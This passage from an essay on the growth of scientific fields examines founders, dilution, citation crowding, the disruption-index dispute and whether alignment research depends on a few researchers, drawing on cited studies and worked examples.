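The phage group also shared its leaders' blind spots. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues published good evidence that genes are made of DNA. Delbrück and Luria had known about the work since 1943, but they disliked biochemistry and did not pursue it. Only Hershey and Chase's 1952 experiment convinced the group, though Hayes considers it less rigorous than Avery's. In *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, a review of a recent history, Arun writes that the group also excluded lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium, because it interfered with their agenda. André Lwoff took it up in Paris. More people with the same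 training would probably not have helped in either case.

### Where biotechnology firms started

By the late 1970s, molecular biology had produced the biotechnology industry. In *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1998) asked why the early firms started where they did. They defined a star as someone who, by 1990, had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 papers reporting such sequences. The 327 stars worldwide made up less than 1% of the authors in GenBank, the main database of sequences, but wrote about 17% of the papers.

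Between 1976 and 1989, firms tended to appear in the American regions where stars were actively publishing, even after allowing for the presence of leading universities and venture capital. Zucker, Darby and Brewer think this was because the new techniques were at first hard to learn without working at the bench with someone who had mastered them. If so, the stars supplied access to know-how, and regions without stars had to wait for it.

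This is evidence about where firms started, not about how many there would have been. If a star had moved from San Francisco to Boston, some firms might have started there instead. The definition of a star also relies on hindsight, since it counts discoveries up to 1990, after the firms had started. A scientist whose firm did well might have become a star because they had more money for sequencing.

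### Neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It adjusts the weights after a mistake. Rosenblatt thus supplied both a problem (how a machine could learn from examples) and a method.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of the method in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A standard illustration is a perceptron with weights *a* and *b*, threshold *t*, and two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, and therefore *t*, so any perceptron that gets the other three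 cases right wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert doubted that extending perceptrons would be fruitful. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, and neural networks then went out of fashion for more than a decade. Funders and researchers had already been moving towards symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols. This shift, Minsky and Papert's book and Rosenblatt's death came so close together that it is impossible to say how much his death contributed to the decline.

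A few people kept working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. They were scattered and most had support from other disciplines, which may be why the work did not depend on any one of them. In the 1980s the physicist John Hopfield drew other physicists into the field. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Several people had invented versions of it independently, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 thesis, so the method would have existed without any one of them. However, it attracted little attention until 1986.

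Neural networks lost favour again in the 1990s, but Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among those who kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from about 1,500 in 2012 to more than 9,000 in 2020.

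In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) became the dominant approach to AI because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. After funding collapsed in the 1980s, the American government pushed AI researchers towards benchmarks, shared tests that score a system by its accuracy on example data. Koch and Peterson explain that this let many people enter the field at once, because a newcomer with a better score did not need a senior figure to vouch for the work.

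If Koch and Peterson are right, the few researchers who persisted mattered less to the field's eventual success than their fame suggests. Somebody would probably have tried large networks once the data and computers were available. But these researchers had kept the methods in use and trained students who could apply them, and without that, success might have come some years later.

### Who kept their influence after 2012

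The newcomers arrived while the founders were alive and more eminent than ever. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* examines what then happened to established machine learning researchers, most of whom had not worked on deep learning. It covers 5,359 people who published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, between 2003 and 2012, and tracks their papers there until 2022. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how closely each person's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones. The study measured a person's impact by the average citation rank of their papers among all papers at the same conference that year.

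Before 2013, staying close to one's earlier work had no clear relation to impact. Afterwards, each additional 10 points of similarity to earlier work was associated with about 1.8 percentile points less impact, but also about 0.28 more papers a year. The impact penalty was near zero until 2015 and then grew. Only about a fifth of it came from old topics losing popularity.

The effect is small. A typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 2.7 places in a ranking of 100. The main model compares each scientist with themselves in other years, so it does not directly show which people lost influence. A separate analysis matched 926 persistent scientists with 926 similar ones who had changed direction more. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, but that difference could easily be chance.

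High output seemed to make people slower to change, much more than high impact did. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 points more similarity, while rising from the 25th to the 75th percentile of impact was associated with less than one point. The people who stopped publishing at the two conferences tended to be junior, less cited and less productive. Newcomers therefore did not displace the old elite. Most of its prolific members stayed, and those who kept to their earlier subjects lost a little ground.

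Deep learning's leaders gained the most institutionally. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference, ICLR, which within a few years ranked with the two older machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

### Organisers and hostile neighbours

The people who matter most to a young field need not be its best researchers. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examines how several fields and movements began. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was then funding the new field of AI risk. One of its cases is law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions. Drawing on a history by Steven Teles, Muehlhauser concludes that much of the field's early success was due to the organising and fundraising of one person, Henry Manne.

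Manne was a star by influence, in the terms used earlier. He ran courses in economics for law professors and federal judges, and founded the first law-school centre for the subject. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his courses. He also ran a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation then funded similar centres at leading law schools, and these centres did not need Manne to run them.

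Manne benefited from the subject being new. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that "doing great work was easy" because hardly anyone had yet applied economics to areas such as bankruptcy law. Newcomers could therefore make their names quickly.

Bioethics grew without a comparable founder. American doctors had neglected medical ethics, and in the 1960s and 1970s theologians and philosophers took it over. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders played a major part. One centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

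Two other fields grew very slowly. Cryonics aims to preserve people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler founded in the 1980s, proposes tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. In both fields, the early advocates wrote for the public before doing much technical work. They were also dismissive of the scientists in neighboring fields, cryobiologists and chemists, whom they most needed to recruit.

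Neighbouring fields responded by shutting out cryonicists and Drexler. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining. When the American government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser is very unsure whether the founders' manners did much to slow the growth of these fields. Most scientists doubt that either technology can work, and that alone might explain the slow growth. The same doubts could have caused the hostility and the lack of recruits. Still, a founder who offends the nearest established field takes a risk for little obvious benefit.

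### When ten fields stopped relying on a few people

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise "without reliance on a particular small group of people or funding sources", which is close to saying that it no longer depended on its founders.

Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. Counting from the first deliberate work on the technology, this took 5 years for AI, 16 for cultured meat and DNA nanotechnology, 17 for genetic circuits, 19 for quantum computing, 26 for RNA vaccines and solid-state batteries, and 63 for fusion power. The median was 18 years. The other two fields had not succeeded after 31 and 40 years, and including them raises the median to 22.5 years, however long they eventually take.

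Quantum computing shows how quickly a young field can become self-sustaining. In 1993 it was a small theoretical subject. The next year Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, which could break widely used codes. By 1996 American government agencies were asking for research proposals, and experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate. Snodin judges that the field was self-sustaining by then. One person's result could thus help end a field's dependence on a few people by giving many others a reason to join.

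In the twenty years before they became self-sustaining, fields tended to acquire early prototypes, a network of researchers, and funders who accepted a risk of failure. A prestigious advocate did not seem necessary. The two fields that had not succeeded were atomically precise manufacturing, which largely overlaps with Drexler's field, and a programme to repair the damage of ageing. They differed from the others mainly in that they had no prototypes and mainstream scientists opposed them.

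These findings are rough. The same person usually decided both when a field became self-sustaining and when each of the other factors was present, typically after 10 to 20 hours of reading. Snodin and Kinniment probably knew of the two unsuccessful fields through futurist and effective altruist circles, where ambitious and unpopular technologies are overrepresented. The findings also depend on how broadly one defines a field. In these data, for example, AI as a whole became self-sustaining by the mid-1970s, when neural network research depended on a few scattered people.

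### What hindsight distorts

Historians mostly choose fields that succeeded or failed memorably. Leverage Research, a group that studies how sciences begin, deliberately starts from mature sciences and works back to their first discoveries, because it wants to know what effective early research looks like. But studying only successes cannot show what caused them. If 80 of 100 young fields have a charismatic founder, and one field in ten succeeds whether or not it has one, then about eight of the ten successes will have had a charismatic founder. The founders will look essential even though they made no difference.

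People also judge a founder's importance in hindsight, often out of gratitude. *Phage and The Origins of Molecular Biology* (Cairns, Stent and Watson, 1966) is a collection of stories by scientists Delbrück had influenced, made as a present for his 60th birthday. Arun notes that several other popular histories read as tributes, and that molecular biology owed much to people outside the phage group. Sociologists have not solved this problem with theory either. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) complained that there were many case studies but few general explanations.

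Even a biased set of cases can refute some claims, however. One field that succeeded without a prestigious advocate is enough to show that a field can do without one. Similarly, bioethics shows that a field can grow without a single dominant founder, and *Phycomyces* research shows that an eminent founder with a talent for organising does not guarantee success.

Two further patterns are less certain, but they rest on comparisons within fields and not only on the fact that a field succeeded. The first is that fields seem to outlast their founders when the founders train students. Phage research nearly died out when its pioneers left no students, but flourished when Delbrück left after training many. Law and economics likewise spread to schools that Manne did not run. Success also attracts students, so the causation may run both ways, but it is hard to see how either field could have outlasted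 its founder without people trained to continue it.

Second, outsiders entered these young fields in large numbers while the founders were still active, whereas in the biomedical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, they came in after a star died. They usually entered once there was a result they could build on and a way to check their own work. Phage researchers had standard strains and a summer course, and deep learning researchers had AlexNet and benchmarks. Funding often arrived at about the same time, so these histories don't show how much of the entry was due to the funding and how much to the result.

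The histories contain the least evidence about what happens when a field loses a founder before anyone else has been trained. The closest case is phage research after Schlesinger and Burnet, where a successor appeared after only a year or two. But fields that ended with their founders are hard to find, because few people write histories of them.

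## What growth does to the quality of a field

The young fields that outlasted their founders did so by taking in many new people. Critics of fast growth say that it lowers a field's quality, and some alignment researchers say this about their own field. The complaint can mean any of four things:

- The average researcher gets weaker. Dilution is a fall in the average quality of a field's researchers or work as the field grows.
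- The best work gets worse.
- Good work gets harder to notice.
- Senior people lose research time to newcomers, whom they have to train, manage and review.

A field can have any one of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ. For example, turning away weaker applicants would raise the average quality of work but do little for a good paper that nobody reads. There is fair evidence for dilution, and good evidence that researchers in very large fields concentrate their attention on a few old papers. There is little evidence that the best work gets worse, and hardly anyone has measured how much time senior people lose.

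### A field that quadruples

Suppose a field has 100 people who average 10 units of useful research a year. It then takes in 300 people who average 4.

| | People | Average output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Newcomers | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Whole field after growth | 400 | 5.5 | 2,200 |

The average falls by almost half while the total more than doubles. Someone who read a few papers at random would think the field had declined badly, even though the original members are working as well as before.

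Now suppose that ten senior people had produced 600 of the first 1,000 units, and that they lose 60% of their time to the newcomers. The field loses 360 units, which leaves 1,840. Growth still raises total output if the newcomers average more than 360/300, or 1.2 units each. More generally, if *n* newcomers take up a share *t* of the time of seniors who would otherwise produce *S* units, the newcomers must average at least *tS*/*n* units each to make up the loss.

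Newcomers usually produce little at first. If these 300 spent two years learning and produced nothing, output would drop to 640 units a year, and the field would lose 720 units over those two years. Once the newcomers reached 4 units each a year, the field would produce 840 more units a year than it did at the start, even if the seniors never got their time back. The field would make up the loss before the end of the third year. If many of the newcomers left straight after their training, recovery could take far longer.

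The weakest assumption here is that all units are interchangeable. Each senior researcher goes from 60 units to 24. If the 36 lost units included choosing the problems that everyone else works on, no number of ordinary papers could replace them. The total is a good measure when results add up, as when many people each test a different drug, but a poor one when a field needs a single solution to a hard problem, because then only the best attempt counts.

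### The best of a larger group

Adding people can't by itself make the best work worse, because the best of 400 people is at least as good as the best of any 100 of them. How much better depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ability.

Price noted that, among the most productive authors, the number with at least *n* papers falls as 1/*n*². Suppose useful output follows the same pattern, so that the share of people who produce at least *x* units is (5/*x*)². Average output is then 10 units per person, while one person in 100 produces at least 50 units and one in 400 produces at least 100. If a field had four times as many equally good people, we would therefore expect its best member to produce about twice as much.

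If output follows a bell curve with the same average, extra people matter much less. The table gives the expected output of the best person in each case. The bell curves have a standard deviation of 2, and the weaker newcomers follow a distribution of the same type with an average of 4.

| | Long upper tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people averaging 10 | 89 | 15.0 |
| The same 100, plus 300 averaging 4 | 108 | 15.0 |
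| 400 people averaging 10 | 177 | 15.9 |

If researchers' output has a long tail, even much weaker newcomers raise the expected output of the field's best researcher by about a fifth, and about one time in three that researcher is a newcomer. Under the bell curve they don't raise it, because the best of the 300 newcomers would produce about 9.8 units, less than the average original member.

Scientific output has a long tail, so the first column looks more realistic. (Price's square-root rule, which implies that growth would add mostly minor researchers, does not fit the data.) But if the long tail came entirely from the Matthew effect, recruiting more people would mostly change who became a star and do little to improve the best work.

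Growth could still harm the best work indirectly, by taking up the time of the people who do it or by making it harder to notice among other papers.

### Whether the average researcher gets weaker

The same rate of progress now takes many more researchers than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. It found the number rising and productivity falling sharply across industries, products and firms. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so their research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18.

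Part of the fall comes from measuring progress in percentages, so it does not mean that chip researchers have become less able. Suppose ten researchers add 10 units of knowledge a year to a stock of 100, which is 10% growth. When the stock reaches 200, 10% growth takes 20 units a year, which requires 20 researchers if each does as much as before. Measured in transistors, today's chip researchers achieve far more than their predecessors, since doubling every two years for forty years multiplies density about a millionfold. Another explanation is that researchers solve the easier problems first.

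Growth may also lower the average ability of a field's researchers. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) model economic growth when workers choose between research and other jobs. If the people best suited to research choose it first, an expanding research sector has to recruit less suited people. Using data on earnings in different sectors, they estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in research productivity to this decline, and they expect the effect to be transitional because it comes from the expansion itself.

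This is the most direct evidence for dilution, but it uses a model to infer researchers' ability from their pay rather than testing them directly. It also covers research as a whole, and young fields may differ. The first members of a young field may be the people who happened to hear of it, not the most able of everyone who might have joined. If better pay and more prestige later attract stronger applicants, average ability could rise.

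Some apparent dilution comes from researchers' ages. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades. The quality of a given scientist's work declined steadily over their career, but the decline was easy to miss because more able scientists kept publishing for longer. Young researchers are therefore less able on average than the older ones who remain, even though each person does their best work early. Marschke said in UAlbany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* that this creates a trade-off for funders who move money from older to younger scientists.

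A field that has just grown quickly has an unusually large share of young people. Its average ability would fall for a while even if each new cohort were as good as the last, and would recover as the weaker members left.

A funder deciding whether to expand a programme needs to know how strong the next person it would support is. That person may be much weaker than the average or hardly different from the last one accepted. In the Dutch grant competition described earlier, reviewers could barely distinguish the lowest-ranked winners from the highest-ranked applicants who were rejected, so funding a few more people would probably have lowered quality very little. But that comparison covers only people near the cutoff, and quadrupling a programme would reach applicants ranked much lower.

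### Crowding in very large fields

A field's canon is the small set of papers that its researchers keep citing most. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans argue that when a field publishes too many papers at once, its canon stops changing.

They propose two mechanisms. One is that when there are too many new papers to consider each on its merits, readers and reviewers use shortcuts, such as asking which famous paper a new one resembles. Authors respond by tying their work to famous papers, which then collect even more citations. Ideas that fit no familiar category are harder to get published or read.

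The other mechanism is competition among new ideas, which they compare to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none goes far. Similarly, a promising idea usually needs time to pass from reader to reader, and too many rivals can stop it from spreading.

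Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, which the Web of Science database divides into 241 subjects. They measured inequality between papers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers get the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all. It was around 0.5 in the largest fields. In electrical and electronic engineering, citations became more concentrated as the field grew:

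| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" measures stability by comparing the order of a field's fifty most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The paper estimates a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In fields of 100,000 papers a year, the yearly citation counts of the top 1% of papers held steady on average. Counts fell by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1%, and by close to a quarter for those from the top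 fifth percentile down.

Papers that reached the top of a large field also got there faster. Using papers from 1980, Chu and Evans estimate that in a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that ever reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so. In a field with 100,000, it took less than a year. They conclude that papers in large fields seldom rise by gradually gaining readers. In such a field, a paper that few people read at first may never become widely read.

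The age of a field could explain much of this. A new field tries many directions, then settles on a productive one and grows because of it. Chu and Evans write in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their analyses "cannot rule out this explanation directly". When they controlled for calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would raise it by 0.18, well under half of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74.

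Chance probably explains some of the difference in stability too. A paper that averages 10 citations a year will often get 7 or 13, so the top fifty papers in a small field change places constantly. For a paper that averages 1,000, chance variation is only about 3%. This would make the order more stable in large fields even if readers behaved the same way in every field, though it would not explain why the top papers' share of citations grows.

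Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same person became about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when an author wrote the paper mattered far more than its size when they started. So even experienced researchers change how they cite when there is too much to read. Weaker newcomers do not seem to be responsible for this change, and raising the standard of recruits would not prevent it.

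A field can also keep advancing while its most-cited papers stay the same. The same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring quantities of protein, and biologists cite it because they still use the method. Chu and Evans agree that the field is hardly stagnant. Showing that good work goes unnoticed would also require finding neglected papers and judging them independently of their citations, which Chu and Evans did not do.

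These results apply only partly to young fields. A field of 400 people might publish several hundred papers a year, which is near the bottom of the range that Chu and Evans studied, where the canon was least stable. If such a field overlooks good work, a more likely reason is that its members disagree about what counts as good.

### Declining disruptiveness

Chu and Evans also report that papers in large fields are less likely to displace earlier work. They measured this with the disruption index, sometimes called the CD index, which counts three groups of later papers. *F* is the number that cite the new paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is

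(*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 6 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. By Chu and Evans's estimate, 49% of papers score above zero in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in a field that publishes 100,000.

A low score does not mean the work is poor. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made earlier models obsolete. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22, because it built on theorems that physicists kept citing.

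Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010, using citations from the five years after publication. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline.

However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, this means that growth mostly added papers that extend earlier work, without reducing the number that break with it. Park and colleagues doubt that falling quality explains the decline, since disruptiveness also fell in leading journals and among Nobel-winning papers. They also found that papers tended to be more disruptive where a field's stock of papers had grown, though the opposite held for patents.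 They think the decline comes partly from scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

#### The dispute over the data

A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite its references. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a fault in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with this score out of a chart in the original study, although the calculations still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

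They argue that most of these scores are errors. They checked 100 papers listed without references in SciSciNet, an open database, and 93 did have references. Such entries make up a larger share of the older papers in the database, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science stayed the same.

*Nature* published their critique in August 2026, together with a reply. The critique's title now says only that errors "can partially drive" the decline, although VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, still says that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had already defended the original study at length in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They point out that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' data are not research. The data include editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies*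 guides, which have no references because such works seldom do. The critics also checked 100 papers. The Web of Science, the original study's main source, includes 48 of them and lists references correctly for 45 of those.

Park and colleagues then applied the critics' statistical correction to the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an ordinary paper and a Nobel-winning one. This is much smaller than the raw falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. Both sides can therefore be partly right, since some decline remains but most of the original drop seems to depend on how one treats papers without references and on other changes in citation habits. They still disagree about the Web of Science data. The Economist reports that Holst's team reconstructed the original analysis and stands by its critique,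 but that Funk considers the reconstruction improper.

#### What the index measures

Better data would not settle whether the index measures disruption. A paper's score falls when later papers cite it alongside one of its references, and a longer reference list makes this more likely. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found this effect even in randomly shuffled citation networks. Reference lists have grown longer over time, so the effect could by itself produce a decline in scores. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the original index does not depend systematically on the number of references, and that Huang and Xie's alternative introduces such a dependence.

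Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the index on papers that had won prizes or similar honours. If one picks a Nobel-winning paper and another paper at random, the standard index ranks the Nobel paper higher only about 53% of the time, little better than chance. For papers linked to the Lasker Awards in medicine, the figure is 31%. Citation counts rank the honoured paper higher 99.9% of the time for the Nobel papers and 97% for the Lasker papers. The test is somewhat unfair, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because prizes reward importance, and important work such as Kohn and Sham's need not be disruptive.

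The disruption index also gives odd results when used to compare countries. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, re-examined data from another study and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suspect that the index partly reflects citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems.

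Studies using other measures have also found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, and many of the studies it lists use versions of the same index. But others analysed the text of patents, the rate at which new firms displace old ones, or similarities between products, and also found declines. One exception is relevant to young fields. AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while it was growing very fast, although AI patents became less disruptive.

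None of this shows that growth makes the best work worse. Even Park and colleagues, who report the steepest decline, found about as many highly disruptive papers at the end of the period as at the beginning. But their finding also counts against the hope that the best work improves as a field grows, because many more researchers should then have produced many more such papers. One possible reason they didn't is that only a few papers in any area can replace what came before, however many researchers work in it.

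### Machine-learning conferences and senior people's time

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had 90 papers in 1987, according to Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions. Spending twenty minutes on each accepted paper would take 44 working weeks, so most researchers must rely on shortcuts of the kind Chu and Evans describe.

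The reviewing involved 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs, according to NeurIPS (2025). Area chairs oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, and senior area chairs oversee the area chairs. There were about 11 submissions per area chair and 90 per senior area chair. The programme chairs wrote that growth had made it harder to fill these roles, and discussed its effect on the consistency of decisions.

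A larger field has more reviewers as well as more papers, so each person need not spend more time on ordinary reviewing. If every submission received four reviews, each reviewer would write about four, however large the conference became. Experienced people are harder to add. Submissions grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, so if it takes six years to become a good area chair, today's candidates started when the conference was about 2.7 times smaller. In a field that doubled every year, the conference would have been 64 times smaller.

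So the burden on senior people depends more on how fast a field grows than on how large it is, and it should ease when growth slows. A field can also reduce the burden by changing how it reviews. In 2026, NeurIPS ran an experiment on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews (NeurIPS 2026). It also hosted presentations of 88 papers that journals had already accepted, a small number compared with its usual programme.

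These figures describe a workload but do not show how much research anyone gave up. Measuring that would require comparing the output of senior people who took on many newcomers with that of similar people who did not, and allowing for the fact that the most productive researchers attract the most students. The 60% in the worked example is therefore an assumption. Time spent on newcomers is also not simply a loss, as the German mathematics students and the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor showed.

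## Whether alignment research depends on a few people

Some well-known alignment researchers think that their field's progress still comes from a handful of people, even though it now has hundreds of members. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. A few people produced most of the field's important ideas.
2. Nobody else would have produced those ideas soon.
3. The people who joined later have not matched them.
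4. Progress in alignment research therefore depends on those few people.

The fourth step does not quite follow from the first three, because they describe the past. Once a researcher publishes an idea, others can keep using it even if the researcher leaves the field. Future progress depends on the same people only if the field still needs ideas of that kind and they can still supply them. Someone could consistently believe that alignment research would hardly exist without its founders and that it could now continue without them.

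### Who writes the papers

Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected papers and forum posts about alignment for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). Most authors had written fewer than five of these pieces, while six had written more than 60. In "alignment foundations", a theoretical subfield, the five most prolific authors had written up to 444 of the 988 pieces, or 45%, though the true share may be lower because pieces that two of them wrote together count twice. In another subfield, "tool alignment", the top five had written at most 75 of 593, or 13%. So even in 2022, only part of the field seemed to depend on a few people. These counts also give a short forum post the same weight as a year-long project, which favours people who blog a lot.

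Most of today's literature was published after that count. At the conferences that *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined, the number of AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers published since 2020. About half were on AI safety and half on AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as bias. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% appeared on only one paper. That is more than the 61% expected under Lotka's law, but fast growth would raise the figure in any field, since people who published their first paper in 2025 have had little time to write a second.

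Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects safety and ethics research. Two researchers who haven't written together can still be linked by a chain of co-authors, for example if both have written with a third person. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations between people in the same field rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. Removing the top 400 raised it to 90.7%.

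The simulation assumed that everyone else would keep the same collaborators, but after a real departure, the remaining researchers could find new ones. The results also concern the links between safety and ethics, and alignment research could lose all of those links and still make progress on its own problems.

A study within AI safety has similar limits. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science students at Columbia University, maps the coauthors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that a small group of people with several affiliations held the network together. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest chain of coauthors between two others. Most had changed employers in mid-career, often between a university and a company. Anyone who makes such a move connects their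 old coauthors to their new ones in the network, even if neither group benefits from the link.

The students picked the 200 papers by hand, starting from those that practitioners treat as landmarks. Readers objected that this was too few. One pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. The 200 papers also had 1,815 different authors, or at least nine per paper on average. With author lists that long, authorship is weak evidence of who had the idea.

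The evidence on authorship therefore supports the first premise for the older theoretical literature, but not for the field today. It also measures output and connections, whereas the premise is about important ideas. Judging where those ideas came from requires tracing the origins of particular lines of research.

### Where the main lines of work came from

In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 dated events, traces the method to a 2016 list of research problems and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind.

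By 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues had already trained simple agents on people's preferences between behaviours, and the 2017 paper made the approach work with deep neural networks. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to find such a method, since a chatbot that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. Somebody else would probably have developed it within a few years, though perhaps without the same interest in using it to make AI safe.

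Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations take place inside a neural network. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates it to March 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" series of articles. In related work, David Bau and colleagues at MIT had been matching individual neurons to concepts since 2017. Olah's group went further by trying to explain how neurons work together, and it is harder to say when someone else would have made that the goal.

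Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. One of its problems is how to design an agent that pursues a goal but does not resist being switched off. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013. Philosophers and economists had long studied rational choice, but few of them asked what it implied for controlling a machine. The second premise looks more plausible for this line of research than for the other two.

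Far more people now work on the first two lines than started them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted papers on arXiv by searching for keywords:

| Year | Learning from human feedback | Mechanistic interpretability | All AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
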